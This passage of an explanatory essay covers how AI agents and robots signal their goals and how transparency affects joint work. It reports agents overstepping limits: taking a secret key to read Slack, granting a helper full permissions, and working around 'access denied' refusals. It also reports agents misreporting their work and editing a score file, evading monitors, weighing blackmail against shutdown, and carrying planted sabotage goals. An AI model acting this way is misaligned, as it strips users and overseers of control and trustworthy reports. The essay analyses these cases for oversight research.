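| Plan: find the code that sends the message, remove the repeat, run the tests | The agent's intention and next actions | The agent may have misunderstood the goal, or may drop the plan when a step fails |
| Permission request: may I restart the message service? | The next action, before it happens | She sees only the actions that the agent chose to ask about |
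| Progress report: cause found, now testing | The current state of the work | The agent may report a step as finished when it only tried it |
| Action log: files read, commands run, lines changed | What the agent has done | The log gives no reasons and may be too long to read |
| Final summary: fault fixed, all tests pass | Whether the agent treats the goal as reached | The agent may claim a check that it never ran |
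| Chain of thought | Reasons, doubts and rejected options | The text may leave out whatever decided the matter |

The goal is the hardest thing to find in this material. An agent trying to fix the fault and one trying only to make the tests pass could write the same plan and summary. They might behave differently only if the tests passed while the robot still announced everything twice.

### What users and agents have to tell each other

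*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve communication problems that arise before, during and after a job. Five concern what the agent must convey to the user, three concern what the user must convey to the agent, and four affect all communication between them.

One of the four general problems is how the agent can help the user verify its behaviour. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent fixing a bug in a code repository. It may not realise that the fix must also work with older versions of the software. It may change the program but not the tests, write something insecure, or remove an unrelated function. It could make any of these mistakes and still write a confident summary. The user therefore needs to check how the agent understood the request, as well as whether she understands its plan.

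Another general problem is that an agent may act differently on the same request. Language models choose their words partly at random, and even with the randomness turned off, changes in the agent's surroundings as it works may affect what it does. A programmer whose agent asked before restarting a service last week can't be sure it will ask today.

Bansal and colleagues drew their list from experience of building agents and from earlier research, so it does not show how often users run into each problem. More recent work suggests that users' corrections are unreliable too. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people gave AI models infrequent, low-quality feedback. It also cites Dhanorkar and colleagues, who distinguish four forms of oversight in software development: setting limits beforehand,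 planning together, watching the work and reviewing it afterwards. The programmer's plan is useful for planning together, but a summary arrives only in time for a review.

### Permission requests and the actions nobody asks about

A permission request is the most practical of the six signals because the person can still say no. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes a test of a written policy on when an agent should stop and ask, for example before a purchase. The models worked in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and every task could be completed safely.

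The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unintended outcome in 18.8 per cent of cases without the policy and 8.0 per cent with it. Its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, and its rate of leaking data was about the same either way (4.3 and 4.5 per cent). A rule about when to ask evidently helps a careless agent a good deal, but adds little to one already trained to be careful.

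Such a rule is also a fixed code, and it covers only the actions its writers thought of. OpenAI gives two examples from a simulation in which Astra continued tasks that the company's employees had once given to coding agents. In one, the user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access key from the settings of a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system, without asking. In the other, the user wanted an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available permission and switched off the setting requiring it to ask before each action. Cases this serious were rare, with 34 flags in 54,218 tasks. But a user who saw no request for permission in either case could easily have concluded that none was needed.

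The software around an agent can also refuse a request, for example with an "access denied" message. In tests where the agent should have respected such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra in 19 per cent. The stakes were mostly low, and the tests left out safeguards that would probably have stopped many of these attempts.

An agent that asks for permission may not wait for an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions 81 per cent of the time. But 27 per cent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated. OpenAI's summary does not say whether the 27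 per cent is a share of all runs or only of those in which Astra asked. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the Institute could not tell how much this influenced its behaviour.

Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated requests burden people, and that handing someone a decision achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. The programmer can judge whether to restart the message service only if she knows what else depends on it.

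### Checking the summary against the log

People may read only an agent's final summary because it is short and easy to read. OpenAI selected coding tasks that were likely to produce misleading final reports, such as false claims that the model had run a check or was still working in the background. With the most reasoning allowed, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work about four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol's final message left this out about ten times as often as Astra's. Both tests omitted the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

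The action log is the best check on a summary. If the agent claims that all the tests passed, the programmer can look for the command that ran them and its result. But she may not be able to tell from the log why the agent did something. OpenAI notes that when misbehaviour is subtle, it can be hard to distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one by the actions alone. If the agent deletes a test, for instance, it may have done so because it mistook the test for a duplicate or because the test kept failing. To tell which, the programmer needs an account of the agent's reasons that she can trust.

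### Clear explanations and true ones

Legibility requires an observer to infer an agent's goal correctly and quickly, and good prose helps mainly with speed. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test and writes, "Removed a redundant test." The programmer understands this at once. But if the agent deleted the test because it failed, she hasn't learned why the agent acted, even if the test was also redundant, and she won't expect it to delete the next failing test.

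Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation even if the rationale doesn't identify the real basis for it. They also warn that chains of thought can omit factors that influenced an answer, and that somebody can steer a decision by choosing which facts to disclose, even if all of them are true.

Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how far an explanation names the factors that actually produced the answer or action. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor, usually another language model, can infer a particular property of the model's behaviour from the material the monitor is allowed to see.

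Reasoning can be faithful or monitorable without being both. If the agent writes that the test has failed six times, then says it is deleting the test to tidy up, the explanation is unfaithful, but a suspicious monitor may still guess the real reason. If the agent records its real reason in a shorthand nobody else can read, the explanation is faithful but the monitor can't use it. Monitorability also depends on the monitor and what it is checking for, so a model has no single level of it.

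### How researchers test the reasoning text

To find out whether an explanation leaves out a cause, researchers have to know the cause from somewhere other than the explanation. One solution is to supply it themselves:

1. They give the model a question several times and record its answers.
2. They give it the same question with one change, such as a hint that favours a particular answer.
3. If the answers shift, they know that the change had an effect.
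4. They check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change influenced the answer.

Suppose the model chooses answer C in two tries out of ten without the hint and in seven out of ten with it. The hint probably accounts for about five of those seven choices, but nobody can tell which five, because the model would sometimes have chosen C anyway. The method therefore needs many questions on which the change has a clear effect.

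OpenAI tested Astra with a set of evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. Some use the method above. Others give the model a task with few valid solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. A third group asks the monitor about a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. OpenAI gave the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only the reasoning, only the actions and answers, or everything.

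The score is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears, which is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Monitors generally did better when the model had written more, as Guan and colleagues also found. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, although most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote at length. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that often omitted or weakened the evidence. Astra also wrote little or nothing more often than Sol.

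Astra, the newer model, was still less open than Sol in its reasoning on a set of health questions to which the researchers had apparently added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but Astra's reasoning gave grounds that seemed independent of it. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

A reader could also understand all of an agent's reasoning and still not realise that it had broken the rules, because of how the agent worded it. In coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as an ordinary way of organising code. OpenAI does not take Astra's wording as proof that it was deliberately hiding anything.

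Some of the monitor's errors came from the tests. In an evaluation of whether Astra obtained consent, it sometimes relied on approval that the user gave in a later message. A monitor reading only the reasoning had no access to that message.

### What the decline in monitorability means

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the most important things to know about Astra's launch. OpenAI also reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. The company released the model anyway because other tests showed that it respected restrictions more often than Sol did.

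In the simulation with employees' tasks, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of what it is doing, a monitor may miss misbehaviour that it would have caught in Sol. This probably does not explain the whole improvement, because Astra also did better in tests based on the models' actions, such as the one with "access denied" messages.

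The reasoning text may also become less informative because models need it less. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning before it acted, the model could still do many tasks that earlier models could not do without reasoning. Tests by the AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer this mode to users, but the result matters for the other modes too. A reader can see at least some of the steps when a model has to work through a problem in writing, but the text may be little more than a commentary if the model can solve the problem without it.

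Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers of the network more than once. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

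### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can also look for a model's reasons in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes, layer by layer, before it produces each word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates some of these numbers into words. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic.

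The J-lens is based on how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the model's final layer, both at the current position in the text and later on. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is any position from t onwards. To read a new set of activations, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

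lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In this formula, norm rescales the numbers, W_U is the model's own matrix for turning its last layer into word scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The top words on the list are those the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first, although Claude wrote only the sentence it was copying.

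A word on the list might accompany the model's reasoning without affecting it, so the researchers also swapped one word's internal pattern for another's. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, gives the example of asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude normally answers 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Changing the pattern and seeing the answer change is better evidence of a cause than any explanation Claude might have written.

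Another swap shows that a model's statements can be inconsistent with its behaviour. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but carried on in fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Its answer about the language came from a part of its processing that its writing did not depend on.

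### What activations can and cannot show about goals

In one safety test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. Gurnee and colleagues found "manipulation" among the J-lens words while the model typed the false figures, and "realistic" during the sentence where it decided to make the edit. The action log alone would have shown the edit, but the J-lens added some evidence that it wasn't an innocent mistake.

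In another test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results about its maker. Claude did not mention them in its reply and instead described made-up research progress. The J-lens words at that point included "fake" and "injection", the term for text planted to manipulate a model, but a user could not have told from the reply that Claude had noticed anything wrong.

Such words may not show what an agent is trying to do. Gurnee and colleagues also used a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. As Claude read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival", but Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The words may have reflected a temptation, or only an understanding of what somebody could do with the emails. In other experiments, the researchers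 found that mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it.

The J-lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", so the researchers asked whether Claude behaved well because it suspected a test. They removed the patterns for a list of such words and ran the scenario again. The share of runs in which Claude wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent. Claude now attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, but in the great majority it still refused, often saying that blackmail is wrong. The experiment supports the claim that the suspicion was one cause of Claude's good behaviour in this scenario. It does not show that Claude had a standing goal of avoiding shutdown, which would require evidence from many different situations.

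Researchers also cannot conclude that an agent has no harmful goal just because the list shows no sign of one. The basic J-lens covers only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, and the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass these patterns, as Claude's Spanish did.

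The lens did find signs of hidden goals in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. On ordinary programming requests, it found words like "secretly" and "fraud" in a model trained to sabotage code, but nothing similar in the unmodified model. The researchers already knew which model was bad, though, while someone auditing an unfamiliar agent would have to decide which of many words mattered. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which the programmer at the hospital does not have if she rents the agent from a company.

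### Goal files that outlive their meaning

An agent can report its goal faithfully and still be working towards the wrong one if the goal it was given is out of date. This is a particular risk on long projects, where people often keep goals, plans and instructions in files that agents read before they start. Unlike hardcoded common ground, the team can change these files at any time, but somebody has to notice that they need changing.

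Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research saw this in a shared repository they used from March to October 2026. They wrote a file stating the purpose of a meeting with an engineering contact. One agent helped turn the file into a plan, and another used the material to prepare the presentation. The goal was current when they wrote the plan but likely to be obsolete soon after the meeting. The file's wording would not change, so an agent that opened it a month later could mistake the old purpose for a current one.

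Here the software keeps a goal that may no longer apply, whereas the computer in the flight simulator dropped altitude limits that still applied. In both cases the system detects no error, so it doesn't warn the researcher or the pilot. Reading the agent's reasoning would help only someone who knew that the goal had changed.

The repository also held transcripts of 186 meetings, so it contained much of the newer thinking. But the agents consulted goals and plans first, and the researchers found it hard to tell what an agent was taking into account. The repository did not include records of people's conversations with agents.

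The paper describes two other teams. In a group working with biological data, an agent asked the members structured questions one at a time before it began an analysis. Three people gave three different answers to one question, and without it each might have assumed that the others agreed. The questions helped them settle the matter, but their side discussions often never reached the agent. Later, when one member handed agent-written code to another, the recipient could see what the code did but often not why. In a machine-learning team, members came to interpret a shared objective differently between meetings. Agents made this worse by producing more work than any one person could follow.

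Lindley and colleagues call these cases illustrative. They studied four people in the first team and seven in the second, and the third case is their own work. They used AI to help analyse the material, and they have not yet tested the framework they built from it. The cases show how files and intentions can diverge, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does.

They propose checking whether a goal or plan still holds before an action that would be hard to undo or would pass responsibility to somebody else. In the hospital, the agent might ask the programmer whether an instruction from March still applies before it changes how every robot announces deliveries. It need not ask before correcting a spelling mistake. But the agent has to recognise which of its actions are consequential, and the agent that switched off its helper's approval setting did not ask first.

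Even an up-to-date context file, which gives an agent background and instructions for a project, may not help the agent much. According to Lindley and colleagues, Gloaguen and colleagues found in 2026 that these files made agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success at tasks. This may be because an agent can work out much of what it needs from the code but still has to process the file. A team might still keep one so that its members can look up what they told the agent to do.

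## Does revealing more about an agent improve joint work?

Suppose the hospital fits its delivery robot with a screen that shows where the robot is going, why it chose its route and when it should arrive. To judge whether the screen was worth buying, a manager could check whether the nurses now understand correctly what the robot is doing. She could time the deliveries to measure task performance. She could also check whether the nurses' trust matches the robot's reliability, so that they rely on it when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Finally, she could ask them how much mental effort the work takes, which researchers call workload.

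Improving one of these does not necessarily improve another. A nurse may learn from the screen that a delivery will be four minutes late but be unable to do anything about it. She understands more, but the medicine arrives no sooner. If the screen seems so informative that she trusts the robot more and stops reading the labels on the boxes, she will work faster and with less effort. But the robot is no more reliable, and she may not notice if it brings the wrong drug.

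### Three ways to reach for a cup

Legible motion had helped people watching videos guess a robot's goal. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether it would also help people working beside a real robot. Eighteen people from the local community prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which cup it was and collect the matching ingredients from coloured bins. The robot took the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so people had to infer its goal only for the first and third orders. The back cups were much closer together than the front ones, so the third order was the main test of whether legible motion helped.

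Each participant worked with three versions of the robot's software, in varying order. One produced functional motion, which reaches the cup without hitting anything but may twist and turn on the way. Another produced predictable motion, an efficient direct reach. The third used the legibility formula to exaggerate the reach towards the intended cup. All the movements took the same amount of time. The functional planner works partly at random, and the researchers chose the least legible of a small set of its paths. Their results therefore show how badly functional motion can perform, and it may usually do better.

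People identified the cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were quicker. They were slowest by far with functional motion. But the last ingredient did not reach the tray significantly sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.27), although 15 of the 18 people were faster. In the recordings, some people who had inferred the right cup early looked back at the robot to check, which lost them some of the time they had gained. The robot also took longer to do its part than people took to do theirs, so a quicker person may only have waited longer for the cup. On the first order, where the cups stood apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

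The ratings followed a similar pattern. People rated functional motion lower on every scale, including trust, safety and the fluency of the teamwork, but they did not rate legible motion significantly higher than predictable motion on any of them. When they had to choose one program, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible one.

Questionnaire ratings of how clear or trustworthy an agent is may partly measure how well the job went. People tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable than the efficient one, and their ratings of legibility and predictability were closely correlated (0.91). Dragan and colleagues then showed both reaches to 16 people online who were not making tea, and this group chose the efficient reach as the one they had expected about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that people who find a movement easy to work with persuade themselves that they expected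 it.

People's comfort around the robot also didn't show that they understood it. Most kept working while the functional arm moved erratically near them, and complained that it was hard to coordinate with rather than dangerous. The researchers suspect that the laboratory setting made participants trust the robot too much.

### The three levels and the experiments that varied them

Most research on screens is about how much information to put on them. Many studies use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which has three levels: the agent's current state and plans, its reasons, and the future it expects. These levels correspond to those in Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the model in 2014, also drew on a framework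 that describes software agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions, and on research into how a machine's purpose, process and performance affect trust, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017).

Experimenters usually make the levels cumulative, so each level includes the information from those below it. All 17 experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) compared less disclosure with more in this way. Because the highest-level display also contains the most information, any difference in performance between it and a simple display may be due to the kind of information or just the amount.

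Mercado and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this type, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for every mission an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. They did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted, so someone who always accepted it would have been right only 62.5 per cent of the time. Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not.

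Other experiments only partly agree. Bhaskara compared five studies and found that information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that additional information made it worse in two experiments by Wright and colleagues. The studies also differed on whether showing an agent's uncertainty raises trust. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display showed uncertainty. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, showing the agent's reasoning raised trust but adding its uncertainty did not raise it further, and *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports the same. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), participants performed better when shown uncertainty, though they seemed to find the interface less usable.

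### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

An operator can wrongly reject good advice or wrongly accept bad advice, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake disclosure has reduced. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, measured these mistakes separately in experiments with 73 and 88 students. On each of 150 missions, a student chose one of two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone or a boat. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel, how easily others could detect the vehicle, how much each of these mattered for the mission, and conditions such as rain along the route. A program called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right 80 per cent of the time.

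A low-transparency display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each criterion. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle it rated better on each criterion, which conditions it had included and how much each condition changed the score. When the Recommender gave bad advice, it had missed a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. A missed condition had no symbol on the high-transparency chart, so a student could catch the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. But the student had to notice that the symbol was missing, just as the pilots had to notice that their altitude limits had disappeared.

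In the first experiment, students accepted 88 per cent of the good advice with low transparency and 92 per cent with high transparency. They did not get significantly better at rejecting bad advice. To separate skill from a general willingness to agree, Tatasciore and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of good advice that a person accepts, and F is the share of bad advice they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ (read "d prime") means the person is better at telling good advice from bad. A more negative c means they are more inclined to accept advice, whether it is good or bad.

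The table below applies these formulas to 500 missions with a program that is right on 400 of them. The acceptance rates for good advice come from the first experiment, but the rates for bad advice are invented.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted, out of 400 | 352 (88%) | 368 (92%) |
| Bad advice accepted, out of 100 | 30 (30%) | 35 (35%) |
| Right decisions, out of 500 | 422 | 433 |
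| d′ | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| c | −0.33 | −0.51 |

The person with the fuller display rejects 16 fewer pieces of good advice but accepts five more pieces of bad advice, a net gain of 11 right decisions. The fuller display is therefore better only if accepting bad advice does less than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That may be true for advice about fuel consumption but is unlikely for advice about a drug on a hospital ward.

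The real students also became more willing to agree. Their average c moved from −0.30 to −0.48, and d′ did not change significantly. Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four of their earlier ones on nearly the same task. Across all six, high transparency led people to accept more good advice and made them better at telling good advice from bad overall. They also decided faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the program more. But they did not reject more of the bad advice, and they had a stronger bias towards agreeing.

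The rise in trust is hard to interpret because showing people more about a program does not make it more reliable. A higher average rating shows that people trust the program more, but their trust may have been too low or too high before. To find out whether trust follows reliability, researchers have to vary both reliability and transparency. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues did this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, dividing 193 people among four combinations of high or low reliability and high or medium transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues report evidence that transparency can make people less likely to reject good advice from a less reliable system. That corrects trust that is too low, but the pooled results give little sign that transparency corrects trust that is too high.

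Transparency may reduce how often people check an agent's advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), transparency did not make decisions more accurate or change workload, but people verified the automation's advice less. The paper treats this as a benefit, which it is if the display makes separate checks unnecessary. But people might also check less just because a detailed display looks reliable. When the consequences of a mistake were more serious, participants checked more often and were better at rejecting bad advice.

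### Why the results differ

Van de Merwe and colleagues found a general trend in favour of transparency, especially when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. Only two of their 17 experiments found a higher workload. In one of these, people rated the work as more physically demanding, apparently because they had more text to read. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect. If it helps with some tasks and hinders others, an average over ten studies could easily be too uncertain to support a conclusion.

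Time is one likely reason for the differences. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about vehicles. Accuracy fell and workload rose under the shorter limit. Higher transparency still improved accuracy, but it did not make up for the lost time.

Practice also affects whether transparency helps. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students used a different kind of display in each of three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, students with the high-transparency display did no better than those with the low-transparency one. In the last block, those with the high-transparency display accepted more good advice, told good advice from bad more accurately and decided faster. A test that gives people a new display for half an hour could therefore miss a benefit that appears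 later. Most experiments also use people who are new to the work. Of 17 experiments counted by Van de Merwe and colleagues, 12 used non-experts, typically students or local residents, and only four used experts, among whom they included ordinary drivers.

People have more to gain from checking an agent that is often wrong. Mercado's agent was wrong on 37.5 per cent of missions, against 20 per cent for the Recommender, so his participants had more mistakes to catch and more reason to look for them. Those mistakes may also have been easier to see. If the agent was wrong because it did not know what the commander wanted, participants could see that the commander's wishes were missing from its list of reasons. The students using the Recommender had to find a missing symbol or check a sum.

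More information helps only if it bears on the decision. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compared displays with and without a statement of the automation's confidence. Higher transparency led to faster correct decisions and lower workload, but the confidence information had no overall effect on either. An operator may learn from a confidence figure to be careful, but not which part of the advice to check.

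The clearest contrast between helpful and unhelpful transparency comes from Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, described in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). According to van de Merwe and colleagues, licensed operators responded faster to problems and found the work less complex when displays showed automatic activity beside the equipment concerned, and further displays and spoken messages gave more detail. In another experiment, an agent ran the whole plant and two additional screens listed its current and past activities. With these screens, operators understood the situation no better, noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. This may be because watching the agent took their attention away from the plant.

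People may also be looking elsewhere when the agent has trouble. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts, points out that people often automate a job so they can do something else.

### Plans and explanations from language models

A language model can give fluent reasons for anything it proposes. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that asked them to evaluate trust, with and without a model's explanations. With explanations, their accuracy rose by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. The test was small, however, and the rise in average confidence could include more confident mistakes on questions where the explanation was wrong.

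Plans that are nearly right seem to be the harder case. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) summarises an earlier study of language-model agents as everyday assistants, which found that users "can easily mistrust" agents whose plans look plausible but contain subtle errors. "Mistrust" here apparently means trusting them wrongly. A visible plan gives the user a chance to find the error, but it also makes the agent look competent, whether or not the plan is faithful. *Assistant or Actor?* adds that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge both whether it should have acted and whether it acted correctly.

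Checking a plan can also take a lot of work. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) gave participants plans for several cooperating agents, some with errors, and asked them to correct the plans and produce the right answer. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes and included one practice task, four study tasks and some questionnaires. When an agent hands over its whole plan for review, coordinating with it may take more effort than doing the task by hand.

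The timing of an agent's message can matter as much as its content. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an agent that helps somebody learn a language. One day it proposes a time for a review session and waits for approval before changing the calendar, and another day it adds the entries first and reports them afterwards. In the study's test with people, a single intervention that did not suit them sharply reduced their trust. Language models acting as judges were much more tolerant of agents that intervened too far or not far enough, so researchers cannot safely use them to predict how users will react.

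### From simulators to real work

Nearly all the measurements come from laboratories. The tea-order experiment used a physical robot but an artificial task, and the vehicle experiments took place at computer screens. The nuclear operators were professionals, but they worked in a simulator. Van de Merwe and colleagues were willing to include studies of real operations, but all 17 experiments that met their criteria took place in controlled settings. Participants in such studies have little to do except focus on the agent, so the benefits could shrink on a busy ward, just as people's scores fell when Schreiter's robot moved from online video to a museum.

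Airline crews disclose their intentions in real work. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe a routine called Verbalize, Verify, Monitor in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. A pilot announces a change to the autopilot's mode before making it. The other pilot confirms that the change fits the plan, and both watch the result. The routine has not been compared with a silent cockpit in controlled experiments, as displays have, and the good safety record of airlines has many causes. But the routine avoids several of the problems with screens. The message is short and comes just before the action, and the pilot can tell from the reply whether the colleague was listening.

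### Disclosure that adapts to the person

If the right amount of information depends on the person and the moment, an agent could vary how much it gives. Li and colleagues propose this as part of their design space, a scheme that classifies each message by what it reveals (using the same three levels of transparency), which time span of the task it concerns and which of the person's senses it uses. They recommend showing reasons and predictions when a person is unfamiliar with the task or is planning it, and short reports of the current state when the person is experienced or has to act quickly. The system would continuously estimate the person's situation awareness, adding detail when awareness fell below what the task required and removing detail when it was sufficient.

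Li and colleagues apply the scheme to three imagined cases, but report no experiment that compares adaptive disclosure with a fixed display. A delivery drone beeps as it descends into a garden, a robot tells a worker through a vibrating wearable device that it is ready to drill, and a car projects two possible routes onto the road so that the driver can choose. In all three cases, the designer has chosen the message and the channel beforehand, and nothing changes in response to how well the person understands. Li and colleagues also mention several pilot deployments, but give no measurements from them.

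Estimating awareness is the difficult part. Li and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes, and cite studies in which gaze corresponded closely with standard measures of awareness. They link gaze mainly to the lowest level of awareness, perception, and suggest direct questions to find out whether a person understands the situation and can foresee what comes next. A camera on the hospital robot might therefore detect that a nurse had not looked at the screen, but it could not so easily detect that she had read "Ward 6" and thought the robot had already been there. The robot could ask her, but frequent questions would add to the workload that the system is supposed to reduce.

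Tatasciore and colleagues tested a related idea, letting people choose how much to see. Students could ask for the high-transparency display on any mission, and doing so took no extra time and added no clutter. They asked for it on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, and about a fifth of them never did. They asked more often on missions they had rated as difficult, but not on those where a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display, and in the first experiment they found the work more demanding when they had to choose. In an earlier study that the paper describes, people who could request information did so on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and about as accurately.

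Software that chose for people would spare them that effort. The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Calhoun on a related choice, how much of a task to automate. The review found that people generally performed better, with less workload, when they set the level of automation themselves than when the system set it. The evidence was limited, and the committee notes that operators are sometimes too busy to change the level. An adaptive display also makes missing information harder to interpret. If the robot's screen gives no reason for a detour, the nurse cannot tell whether the robot has no particular reason or its software left the reason out as something she does not need.

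## Who has to adapt when the agreed signals are not enough?

When the hospital robot takes a detour and its screen gives no reason, the nurse can follow it, ring the pharmacy or wait. Any of these is work that the robot's signals were supposed to save her. There is an argument that such work will always fall to people when an agent can communicate only through a fixed code:

1. No fixed code covers every situation that can come up in joint activity.
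2. When a situation falls outside the code, somebody has to repair the gap.
3. An agent limited to the code cannot repair it.
4. Therefore the person working with the agent has to.

Klein and colleagues describe a traveller who looks up directions on the web. The service offers the fastest route, the shortest route or one that avoids motorways, but the traveller wants the least confusing route. To find it, the service would need to know which parts of the area the traveller knows and which landmarks they would recognise. It can't find this out, so the traveller adapts, perhaps by asking for the shortest route and replacing its most complicated part with a main road they know. Klein and colleagues conclude that in such cases people have to compensate, using their grasp of nuance and of the machine's shortcomings.

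### Can a code cover everything?

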